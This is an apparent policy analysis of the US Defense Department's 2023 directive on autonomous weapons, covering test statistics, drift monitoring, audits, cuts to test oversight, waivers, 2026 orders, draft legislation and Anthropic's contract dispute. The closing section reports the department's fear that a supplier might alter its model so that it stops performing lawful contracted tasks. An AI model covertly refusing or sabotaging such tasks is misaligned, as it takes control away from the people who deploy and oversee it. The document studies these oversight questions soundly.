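A computer can run the munition's software against simulated signals a million times in far less than eight years. It can combine heavy rain, a damaged antenna and six overlapping transmitters, conditions that testers might never manage to produce together on a range. It can also repeat every earlier test after an update. The department requires the services to use automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" when they retest changed software.

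Simulation is very good at finding failures but less good at showing that there are none. A million runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3 in a million, but only within the simulation. If 2% of real flights involve something the programmers left out, such as a signal bouncing off a wet hillside, and the munition makes a mistake on a tenth of those flights, its real failure rate is at least 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Another million runs would not reveal it.

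Live tests are still needed to check the simulation. If it correctly predicts what the seeker will detect on each of 50 varied flights, the reviewers have better reason to trust its other results. If it is wrong on five, they should ask what else it leaves out.

The department's weapons programmes do not seem to make full use of these methods. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's testing policies. It found that the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out practices such as repeated rounds of testing and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a physical system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that few programmes reported having digital twins that fully met its standards, or testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated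 operating environment. But the assessment covers the department's most expensive programmes, such as submarines and bombers, and a small munition should be easier to simulate.

### Adaptive enemies and new software

The 3/n rule is valid only if wartime flights resemble test flights, and an enemy has good reason to make them different. One flight in 10,000 might, by chance, meet a signal that fools the seeker. An enemy who discovered that signal could broadcast it during every flight, from wherever a wrong strike would do the Americans most harm. The failure rate could then rise from 0.01% to nearly 100%, even though the munition had not changed.

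The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Army could give a team of specialists a munition and six months to find ways of fooling it. The reviewers would probably learn more from this than from another thousand routine flights. But nobody could turn the result into a failure rate, because a team that found no weakness might have had less time or imagination than the enemy's engineers might have.

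Frequent updates also weaken the inference because, strictly speaking, each new version of the software starts with no flights. If the Army updated the munition every month and flew each version 300 times, it would make 3,600 flights a year, but the flights of the version in use would never rule out a failure rate below 1%.

In practice, some of the old evidence still applies after a weapon is modified. If engineers add one signal to the library of a munition that uses traditional software, they can often show that the rest of the program works as before. This is harder to show if they retrain a munition's neural network, because retraining can change its response to things it used to recognise correctly. Replaying old sensor recordings through the new version will catch some of these errors, but only in recorded situations.

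Each correction to a weapon makes the reviewers' original evidence a little more out of date, so there is a trade-off between fixing the weapon and understanding it.

### Why limited testing can be enough

The department asks for "sufficient confidence" and an acceptable level of risk, and there is a good case that staged testing, combined with limits on use, can provide both. The reviewers need not reject every weapon with fewer than 30,000 clean flights, because few weapons could ever meet that standard.

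The Army could first fly the seeker, without a warhead, on an ordinary aircraft past hundreds of real transmitters and record which ones it would have attacked. A mistake at this stage harms nobody, and the trials are cheap because they destroy no munitions. Live shots on a range could follow. Units could then start using the munition, but only over open sea or empty desert, and the Army could ask for wider permission once it had a good record there.

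Limits on a weapon's use can provide as much assurance as thousands of tests. Suppose 300 passes over civilian transmitters without a wrong attack have ruled out only failure rates above 1% per transmitter. On a flight past 20 such transmitters, the chance of a wrong attack could be as high as 18%. If the commander chooses an area with only one, the chance is at most 1%. To get the same assurance in the crowded area through testing alone, the Army would need about 6,000 passes without a wrong attack. If intelligence officers are right that an area has no civilian transmitters, the munition's ability to tell them apart from enemy radars hardly matters there.

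The reviewers should also consider what the Army would do without the munition. If the Army would fire unguided rockets at the same radar, a 1% failure rate might be an improvement.

This argument fits the directive fairly well, because the reviewers must consider a weapon's limits in time and area and how the service plans to use it. But the directive does not require a trial period between testing and full use. The reviewers would have to create one by approving the munition only for desert or sea and requiring the Army to return to them before using it elsewhere.

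The argument is much weaker for a weapon that searches for people or vehicles to attack in a city, where no commander can choose an area without civilians. It also depends on crews respecting the limits in a desperate battle, and on somebody noticing if the weapon starts to behave worse than it did in the tests.

### Drift after approval

A weapon's failure rate can rise after approval even if its software stays the same. The enemy may move its radars into towns, for example, or crews may get used to drawing larger search areas. The service that owns the weapon has to monitor for such changes.

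Counting mistakes is a slow way to detect a rise in the munition's failure rate. If the rate rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the next 100 flights would still have a 37% chance of passing without a mistake. The Army also has to find out what each munition hit, which is difficult when the munition destroys itself on impact and the enemy is jamming its radio. If analysts could identify the target in only half of the cases, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 flights would be 61%.

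A better monitoring system would look for early signs of trouble. For example, the munition could record every signal it narrowly accepted or rejected, and transmit the records whenever it had a link. If these close calls became more frequent, the Army would have a warning before the munition struck the wrong target. Engineers have to plan for this early, because a munition built without the necessary memory or radio cannot supply the data later.

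### The audit of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, found that some of the department's AI teams do not know whether anyone will monitor their systems. The report examined how the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. That policy is based on the AI principles that the directive cites and on six "tenets" in a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring.

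GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten parts were the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

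Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets. Eisner reported that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring, according to EconoTimes.

GAO warned that the ten projects it reviewed could not represent the rest of the 378 AI projects the department had reported by February 2026. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans. The tenets are also guidance rather than binding rules. The six teams that had found risks may be the more reassuring ones, since any target recognition system has risks and a team that reports none may not have looked hard enough.

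GAO's audit is relevant to the senior review because the reviewers' AI criterion refers to the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which the department has not finished carrying out. In April 2026, the department's records listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as incomplete. GAO did not examine the review itself, and the audit doesn't show that the reviewers approved a weapon on poor evidence, or even that any of the ten projects needed their approval.

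Few people are available to help. The Responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny also reports an Air Force respondent's complaint that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms. If that were true of a weapon, its testers would struggle to tell which situations its training had left out, and the service would struggle to meet the directive's requirement for technology that its staff can audit and explain.

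The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. Eisner reported that it had done neither by 22 October.

In August 2025, the department made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary. This may improve coordination, but the under secretary who promotes new technology and approves weapons for development now also supervises the official who sets out how to test the weapons' AI.

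### Cuts to the operational test office

The operational test office is the reviewers' best source of independent evidence. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat, and made its director answerable to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and reorganise. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he wrote in a memo that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and held back the rapid deployment of the best weapons. He predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the memo ended all contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask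 for some of it back after 60 days.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, set out the audit's main figures in a letter of protest to Hegseth, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published:

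| Measure | Before the reorganisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes under the office's oversight | 265 | 173 |

GAO attributed the shorter oversight list to several factors, not just the staff cuts. Because the staff fell by about three-quarters and the list by only about a third, each person now has many more programmes to follow. According to the letter, staff also lost access to the central store of test data for roughly two months because a contractor ran it, and by May 2026 the department had still not provided an analysis to justify the cuts.

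Fast-moving programmes get the least attention. The middle tier of acquisition is a streamlined route for prototyping and fielding weapons within about five years, and a new autonomous munition might well take it. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that only 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's list by February 2026. GAO also raised the concern that services might be using this route to avoid operational tests. The directive doesn't allow that for autonomous weapons, since its testing rules apply on every route, but a service can ignore those rules more easily when nobody outside it is checking.

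By 31 July 2026 the office had also taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to the letter. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight has put copies online (POGO, 2026). The senior reviewers can presumably still read the originals, but outside engineers can no longer rely on the office's website to check its findings or point out a test it missed.

The department has a point that central oversight takes time and money, and that the services have their own testers. Those testers may know the weapon better than anyone, but they work for the service that wants to field it. A reviewer who has only their account cannot easily tell whether 300 flights were a thorough test or 30 repetitions at each of ten convenient sites.

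The reviewers could reduce this problem without reversing the cuts by refusing to consider a weapon for fielding until the operational test director had put it on the oversight list and evaluated its tests. This would add only a few programmes to the 173 already on the list, unless there have been far more senior reviews than the public record suggests. The director's office would, however, need people who understood autonomous weapons to evaluate the tests well.

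## Does the review hold when the department wants weapons quickly?

The department can put an autonomous weapon into service without the senior review if the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver, though no waiver is publicly known. In 2026 the Trump administration issued orders to speed up the adoption of military AI and drones. None is known to have removed the review, but one requires the department to update the directive, and others set up organisations that the directive does not expressly require to submit their weapons for approval.

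### The waiver

The 2012 directive let the three approvers ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military operational need". It joined their titles with "and", so they probably had to ask together. Under the 2023 directive, any one of four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver: the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2023 wording also drops "operational" and requires only "urgent military need".

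The old clause was meant for cases where three officials had no time to check every criterion but agreed that troops needed a weapon. The new one also lets a single official request a waiver when colleagues have doubts. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering can request a waiver of the approval for fielding, even though that office has no vote on fielding. The services cannot request waivers themselves, so the Army would have to persuade one of the four officials that its radar-hunting munition was urgent.

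The department may have widened the waiver by removing the word "operational". An operational need suggests that troops on a mission lack something, whereas a military need might include deterring China in three years. The department defines neither phrase, so the change may only have been editorial.

The 2012 text did not allow the Deputy Secretary to waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause covers every requirement in the section on senior review, including the preliminary and full legal reviews. Breaking Defense's statement that both versions let the Deputy Secretary waive "most aspects" of the review is therefore true only of the 2012 version. Paragraph 2.9.c, which is outside the senior review section, still requires a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department intends to buy or modify. Lawyers must therefore still examine a weapon that has a waiver,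 but no senior official has to confirm that they have finished.

Most of the other standards also appear elsewhere in the Department of Defense text, so they survive a waiver.

| Subject | What a full waiver removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | Both approvals | Ordinary acquisition decisions |
| Human judgment, time and area | The reviewers' check | The duty to design the weapon to meet these standards |
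| Risk to non-targets | The requirement that design and planned use account for it | General duties to minimise failures and obey the law of war |
| Testing | The reviewers' check of plans and results | Developmental and operational tests |
| Quick reprogramming | The requirement for weapons without AI | Tests of it for weapons with AI |
| Law | The preliminary review and the reviewers' check of the full one | A legal review of the purchase or modification |

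Under the directive, a weapon with a waiver has to meet nearly the same standards as any other, but the service that wants it is mostly left to judge for itself whether the weapon meets them.

A waiver may also save less time than it seems to. The Army would still have to run the munition's operational tests, even if they took six months, so it would save only the time the three officials needed to study the case. It could save more by running fewer trials, since the directive sets no minimum, and no reviewer would be there to object.

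The department does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a full review after the emergency. A careful Deputy Secretary could add such conditions, for example by allowing a munition in one theatre for six months while reviewers examined it. A waiver is not an approval, so a later version of the munition should need its own review or waiver.

The waiver clause also mistakenly omits paragraph 2.12.c, which requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the exemptions "without specific approval". Read literally, the directive would still bar a commander from using the munition even if the Deputy Secretary had waived its approval. The department would presumably treat the waiver as enough.

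No official has publicly named a weapon that received a waiver. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the U.S. Congress, requires the Secretary to notify legislators of waivers, but those notices need not be made public.

### Replicator and its successor

Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, seven months after she approved the revised directive. Bajak reported that the department wanted to field several thousand expendable vehicles with AI by 2026 to keep pace with China. Hicks described them as "small, smart, cheap, and many".

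A programme like this need not include autonomous weapons as the directive defines them, since its drones could be unarmed or attack only targets that an operator had picked. But the more drones there are, the harder it is to keep a person in charge of each choice of target. An operator who spent ten seconds choosing each target would need almost three hours to choose 1,000. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, while experts told Bajak that faster data processing and communication between machines would push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms.

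The department did not announce any exception to the directive for Replicator. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in September 2023 that the policy was meant to ensure that the department could safely and lawfully field any autonomous weapons it needed. The spokesperson added that the department was "always evaluating potential systems" to see which reviews they required. The statement was about weapons in general, so it does not show whether anything bought under Replicator went to the senior reviewers.

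Buying quickly can also change which approvals a weapon needs. The 2023 text requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. If the Army bought a finished munition that a company had developed with its own money, officials would have no formal development to approve, so the munition would seem to need only the approval for fielding. But the criteria on time and area and on risk to non-targets are only on the list for formal development. Reviewers would not be obliged to verify that the purchased munition met them, although a careful reviewer could still ask.

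When the department is in a hurry, it may also rely too much on contractors' descriptions of their products. Just Security warns that contractors will often use whatever terms win contracts, which makes their descriptions a poor basis for deciding whether a weapon is autonomous.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced Replicator. According to Bondar and Mande's paper for CSIS, the group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Even if only a small share of that money went to weapons outside the exemptions, the same few officials could face far more requests. They would have to take longer, rely more on the working group, or examine each weapon less closely.

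### The orders of 2026

Eisner reported that the department issued a memo in January 2026 promising to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force". On 9 January Hegseth also told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The vendor rule does not replace the senior review. The rule limits what companies can forbid in their contracts, while the directive limits the department itself and requires approval even for plainly lawful weapons. In March, the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest revision.

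The president's order of 5 June matters more because it requires a new version of the directive. It does not mention the senior review, suspend the 2023 rules or specify which of them to change. The White House wants the new version to follow a policy that calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

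The order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. If the department applied this strictly to weapons, the new directive could be tougher than the present one, which lets the radar-hunting munition attack with no radio link to its operator. If the department focused instead on removing barriers, it might drop the second signature or the list of criteria. The order also calls for a classified annex, so some rules affecting autonomous weapons may be secret.

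Hegseth then changed who buys uncrewed systems. At the start of July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. As the job title suggests, the manager answers to the department's leadership rather than to a military service.

Autonomous weapons in this portfolio still need senior approval unless they are exempt, because the approval rule covers every organisation in the department. It is less clear who has to request it, because the directive does not list portfolio managers among those who must submit weapons. This would matter only if the manager ran a programme without a service as the weapon's formal sponsor, since each office could then assume that another was responsible for the request.

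The counter-drone guidance put more direct pressure on officials who cause delays. When Hegseth issued it in late September, a spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In the corrected guidance of 5 November, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

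Vincent also noticed that the November version omits a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with the help of a deputy general counsel. The omission probably doesn't end the second senior approval. The correction removes references to that lawyer's post, according to a footnote, and the line may have been about a different review.

Most counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior approval, but an interceptor that no operator could call off would need it. If reviewers took three months over such a weapon, someone might log the delay as a "risk of inaction", as the memo requires. The memo has no matching record for the risk of acting too soon.

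On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November. The department plans to talk to Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

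A new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, which does not list those authorities. If they included the Deputy Secretary's power to grant waivers, that would be a serious change, but there is no public sign that they do.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the department intends to seek acquisition powers for it. The directive treats combatant commands as users of weapons, except for Special Operations Command, which must also submit the weapons it acquires for review. Unless the department changes this, the command will have no express duty to submit its weapons, even though its mission is to build up uncrewed forces rapidly. Its commander would still be responsible for preventing unapproved use, despite being the person who wanted the weapon.

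### The rewrite

DefenseScoop reported that by mid-June officials were hurrying to rewrite the directive within the 90 days the president had set. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public as of early December. An order to update a policy does not cancel it, so the 2023 text applies until the department replaces it.

Senator Gallego thinks the department has had too little time to study how changes would affect the risks to its own troops. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about an update because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust is reasonable for weapons that soldiers can test themselves, but a rare fault in target selection might not show up until the weapon is in use.

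The president also wants the department to review the directive every year. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new AI can make a policy outdated within six months. Yearly reviews would help with that, and would give the department regular chances to fix problems such as the lack of a duty to submit weapons for senior review. But a weapon can spend several years in development. If the criteria changed each year, the Army could design its munition to meet one list and then have to meet a quite different one before fielding.

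The four approving posts still exist, and Hegseth cannot abolish them with a memo because Congress created them by law. Elbridge Colby took over the policy office and Michael Duffey the acquisition office in 2025, and General Christopher Mahoney became Vice Chairman the same year. Emil Michael led Research and Engineering in June 2026, when Gallego sent him a copy of the letter. Steve Feinberg, whom the CSIS paper names as Deputy Secretary in March 2026, would decide whether to grant a waiver.

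The three officials' posts are more secure than the jobs of the staff beneath them. The department doesn't need to ask Congress before reorganising the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives the requests for review. The department has already cut the staff who oversee operational tests. The three officials could keep their power to approve weapons but have fewer people to tell them what was wrong with one.

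### The cost of delay

Hegseth made the bluntest case for speed in a speech at SpaceX in January. Eisner reported that he complained of committee work that took "months and years" and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend.

He was talking about military AI in general, and he may be right about much of it. A slightly wrong prediction of when a truck will need repairs wastes some of the Army's spare parts, but a munition that is slightly wrong about which radars to attack can kill people on its own side. The senior reviewers have to decide whether a particular weapon is ready, and a general judgement that speed is worth the risk can't settle that.

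Bondar and Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from each engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. They also point to the consequences of putting people at risk. After an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

The F-15E is a good argument for uncrewed aircraft, but not for letting them choose their own targets. Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy, because a drone that depends on a radio link is useless without one. Bondar and Mande propose experimenting now in training and exercises, which the directive already allows without the second approval. The Army could fly the munition in every major exercise for a year and bring the results to the reviewers.

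Delay can still lead to deaths once a war has begun. Suppose that two pilots a month are dying in attacks on enemy radars, and that the munition could replace them. Six pilots would then die during a three-month review. If the review has a one in ten chance of catching a fault that would have killed 40 people, it saves four lives on average, so the Deputy Secretary would do better to waive it. If the chance is one in five, the review saves eight lives on average, which justifies the delay.

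The higher figure seems more likely in an emergency, because engineers have had less time for testing, crews are new to the weapon, and the enemy is looking for ways to fool it. There are also more friendly forces in the area and more outdated information. Early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility, according to NOTUS. NOTUS does not suggest that an autonomous weapon chose the school, but a commander deciding where to send such a weapon would depend on the same kind of data.

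A review that officials can waive for urgent needs is therefore weakest when mistakes are most likely. Deaths from delay are also easier to count than deaths from a fault the reviewers have not yet found, because commanders already know how many pilots they lost last month. An official who weighs the two under pressure will probably waive the review too often.

Mistakes can also delay the military. Gallego warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflights, and he asked whether the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. If the munition hit an ally's radar and the ally closed an air base for a month, the department could lose more time than a review would have taken.

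Some people think a clear review speeds up adoption. The department's 2023 statement to DefenseScoop presented the directive as a way to field autonomous weapons, and Klare expected it to have that effect, though he disliked the prospect. Commanders are more likely to use a weapon they trust, and allies are more likely to let it through their airspace. This is plausible, but there is no public example of a weapon entering service sooner because it passed the review.

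There is little evidence that the review has caused much delay, though its reputation may have deterred some developers. In 2023 Allen told Bajak that the department was still struggling to adopt AI from the previous breakthrough in machine learning. Bondar and Mande blame delays mainly on grand plans that take years to reach the troops and on software built around old equipment. If they are right, most of the department's autonomous weapons would arrive late even if it waived every review.

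## Who outside the department can enforce the review?

Nobody outside the department can approve or reject an autonomous weapon under the directive. Congress receives reports about the review but has no vote on any weapon. Companies can refuse to supply AI for such weapons, but when Anthropic insisted on that limit in 2026, the department began removing its products from military systems.

### What the department must tell Congress

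Each of the last three annual defence acts added a duty to report. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses within 30 days of making any change to the directive, and to explain why. Legislators may therefore hear of a change only after it takes effect. If a new version abolished the second approval on 1 February, the committees might not hear until 3 March, and a weapon could enter service without that approval in the meantime.

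Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report to the same committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports should be the best source on how often officials use the review. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act, notes that they must include weapons that received a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Congress later amended the section so that the reports also cover legal reviews.

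Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is likely to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, has no end date and also applies to "any successor directive". The department therefore can't escape the duty by replacing the directive, although if the replacement had no senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

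The Secretary does not have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, so one expected to last six months could run for three years with only a single notice. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require updates on extended and open-ended waivers, because older waivers might not appear in the annual reports.

None of the three duties would reveal a misclassified weapon. If the Army called its radar-hunting munition semi-autonomous and never asked for approval, there would be no approval or waiver to report. Legislators can ask questions, but the department does not have to answer a letter from a single senator. Senator Gallego's office gave Hegseth until 26 June 2026 to respond to six questions about the planned rewrite. Congress has a stronger tool in its power to refuse funding for a weapon or a whole class of weapons.

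### Putting the review into law

In June 2026, several senators proposed writing rules for autonomous weapons into law. Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and borrows from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

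| Subject | Current directive | Coons-Reed bill | Senate committee's draft | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Three officials | Research and Engineering alone | Reportedly the existing review | Same three officials as now |
| Approval before fielding | Three officials | Research and Engineering, after consulting the Vice Chairman | Reportedly the existing review | Same three officials as now |
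| Exemptions for defensive weapons | Supervised weapons that attack only materiel | Similar, but not limited to local defence of people | Probably close to Coons-Reed | Similar, but not for crewed sites and platforms if the engagement zone includes populated areas |
| Waiver | Deputy Secretary, for urgent need | Only for the updated legal review | Not directly addressed | None |
| Records | Findings that a weapon is exempt | No specific duty to record targeting decisions | Target selection data and logic | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |
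| Incidents | No central record | No central record | Central record | Central record, and reports to Congress twice a year |

Coons and Reed's bill would require one signature at each stage instead of three. The office that promotes new technology would sign, and the policy office would no longer have a vote. The bill would make the review harder to abolish but easier for weapons to pass. It is unclear whether the committee's draft, which is based on the bill, includes the change in signatures. The Arms Control Association writes that the draft would codify the directive's existing review, whose approvers differ from those in the bill.

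In other ways the Coons-Reed bill is stricter than the directive. Approvals would expire after three years, and weapons that the department had already approved or exempted would have to go through the new review unless the bill excepted them. The bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. Taken literally, this could require one under secretary to check hundreds of AI projects, although an exception for systems that are not weapons might remove most of them.

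The bill's most unusual provision comes closer than anything in the other bills to giving legislators a vote on a weapon. It covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors, such as a munition that has lost its radio link. The Secretary could exempt such a weapon from the bill's rules after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would then have to notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

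A congressional committee's power to block a weapon might not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress must pass a law to overturn an executive decision, so one chamber cannot do it alone. The same reasoning should apply to a single committee. The department might respect a committee's objection anyway, because these committees help set its budget.

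The HALO Act would keep the current approvers and tighten the exemptions. It would exempt a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon lacked the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", whereas the directive's exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to function. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, might then lose their exemption. An air defence battery whose engagement zone included a city would also need the review, and the approvers would have to certify that it could distinguish military targets from civilians.

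Schiff would also restore the safeguard for lost communications that the department removed in 2023, and extend it from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could then attack only targets an operator had already selected. The Army could no longer send its munition to search for radars in a jammed area, which is the main reason for building it. This goes far beyond codifying the directive, though supporters of a ban on such weapons might welcome it.

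The HALO Act's exception for urgent defence that is unlikely to hurt anyone is also ambiguously worded. It covers "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but the words could also describe the drones themselves.

Neither of these bills keeps the Deputy Secretary's waiver. Coons and Reed would let the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering temporarily waive the updated legal review during a conflict or for "compelling national interest". This is odd because even the directive's waiver leaves a legal review in place. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the directive's waiver would be compatible with the Senate committee's draft.

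The best ideas for recording incidents come from Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It would create a central incident record, modelled on aviation safety reporting, that includes cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire. If the munition locked on to a civilian radar and its operator stopped the attack, the Army would have to report the near miss.

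Kelly would also bar the department from fielding any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision until the operational test director certifies it. This would give the decision to an official who does not want the weapon for their own service, though the director's office has lost most of its staff. The bill's design rules require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design", so the Army could argue that a munition built to work without a radio link need not allow either.

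None of these proposals appears to be law as of early December 2026. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. House leaders also planned to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In November, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans still referred to the defence act by its Senate bill number in their budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, which suggests it had not been enacted. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

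The House committee's version leaves more to the department. It would give the department a year to update the directive and require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. If the two chambers agree on something close to this text, the department will still decide who approves a weapon.

### Five seconds to decide

A rule could also apply to each attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defences that must react quickly, such as Phalanx, would be exempt.

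ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps until about seven. One of its sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task was rather different from that of an officer judging a radar track. ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum and accepts that operators also need training and clear displays. But it also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, cannot process and override a machine's recommendation, which would make five seconds too short.

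More time does not help an operator who misunderstands the system. After the first Patriot shootdown, the Army kept launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. In the later accident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status without knowing or remembering that this would make them fire automatically.

Still, an inspector could use a weapon's logs to check compliance with a time limit far more easily than compliance with "appropriate levels of human judgment". The limit would also apply to weapons that had already passed the senior review. Its main weakness is that no one can send a decision to a munition without a radio link, so commanders would need waivers for the missions where autonomy is most useful.

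### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic tried to limit the department's use of AI by contract. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

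The Congressional Research Service traces the dispute to reports that the military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about this use, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict other uses. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

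The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department then ordered staff to remove it from its systems within 180 days.

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might "prove critical for our national defense", but that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them. The department wanted to decide for itself how to use a product lawfully. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract.

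Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and found the department's fear of manipulation reasonable (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

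Both sides had reasonable concerns. The department's troops could die if a supplier disabled software they relied on, and a company is a poor substitute for an elected government in deciding how to fight a war. But Anthropic probably knew more than the department about how its model fails. The dispute was partly hypothetical, because the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

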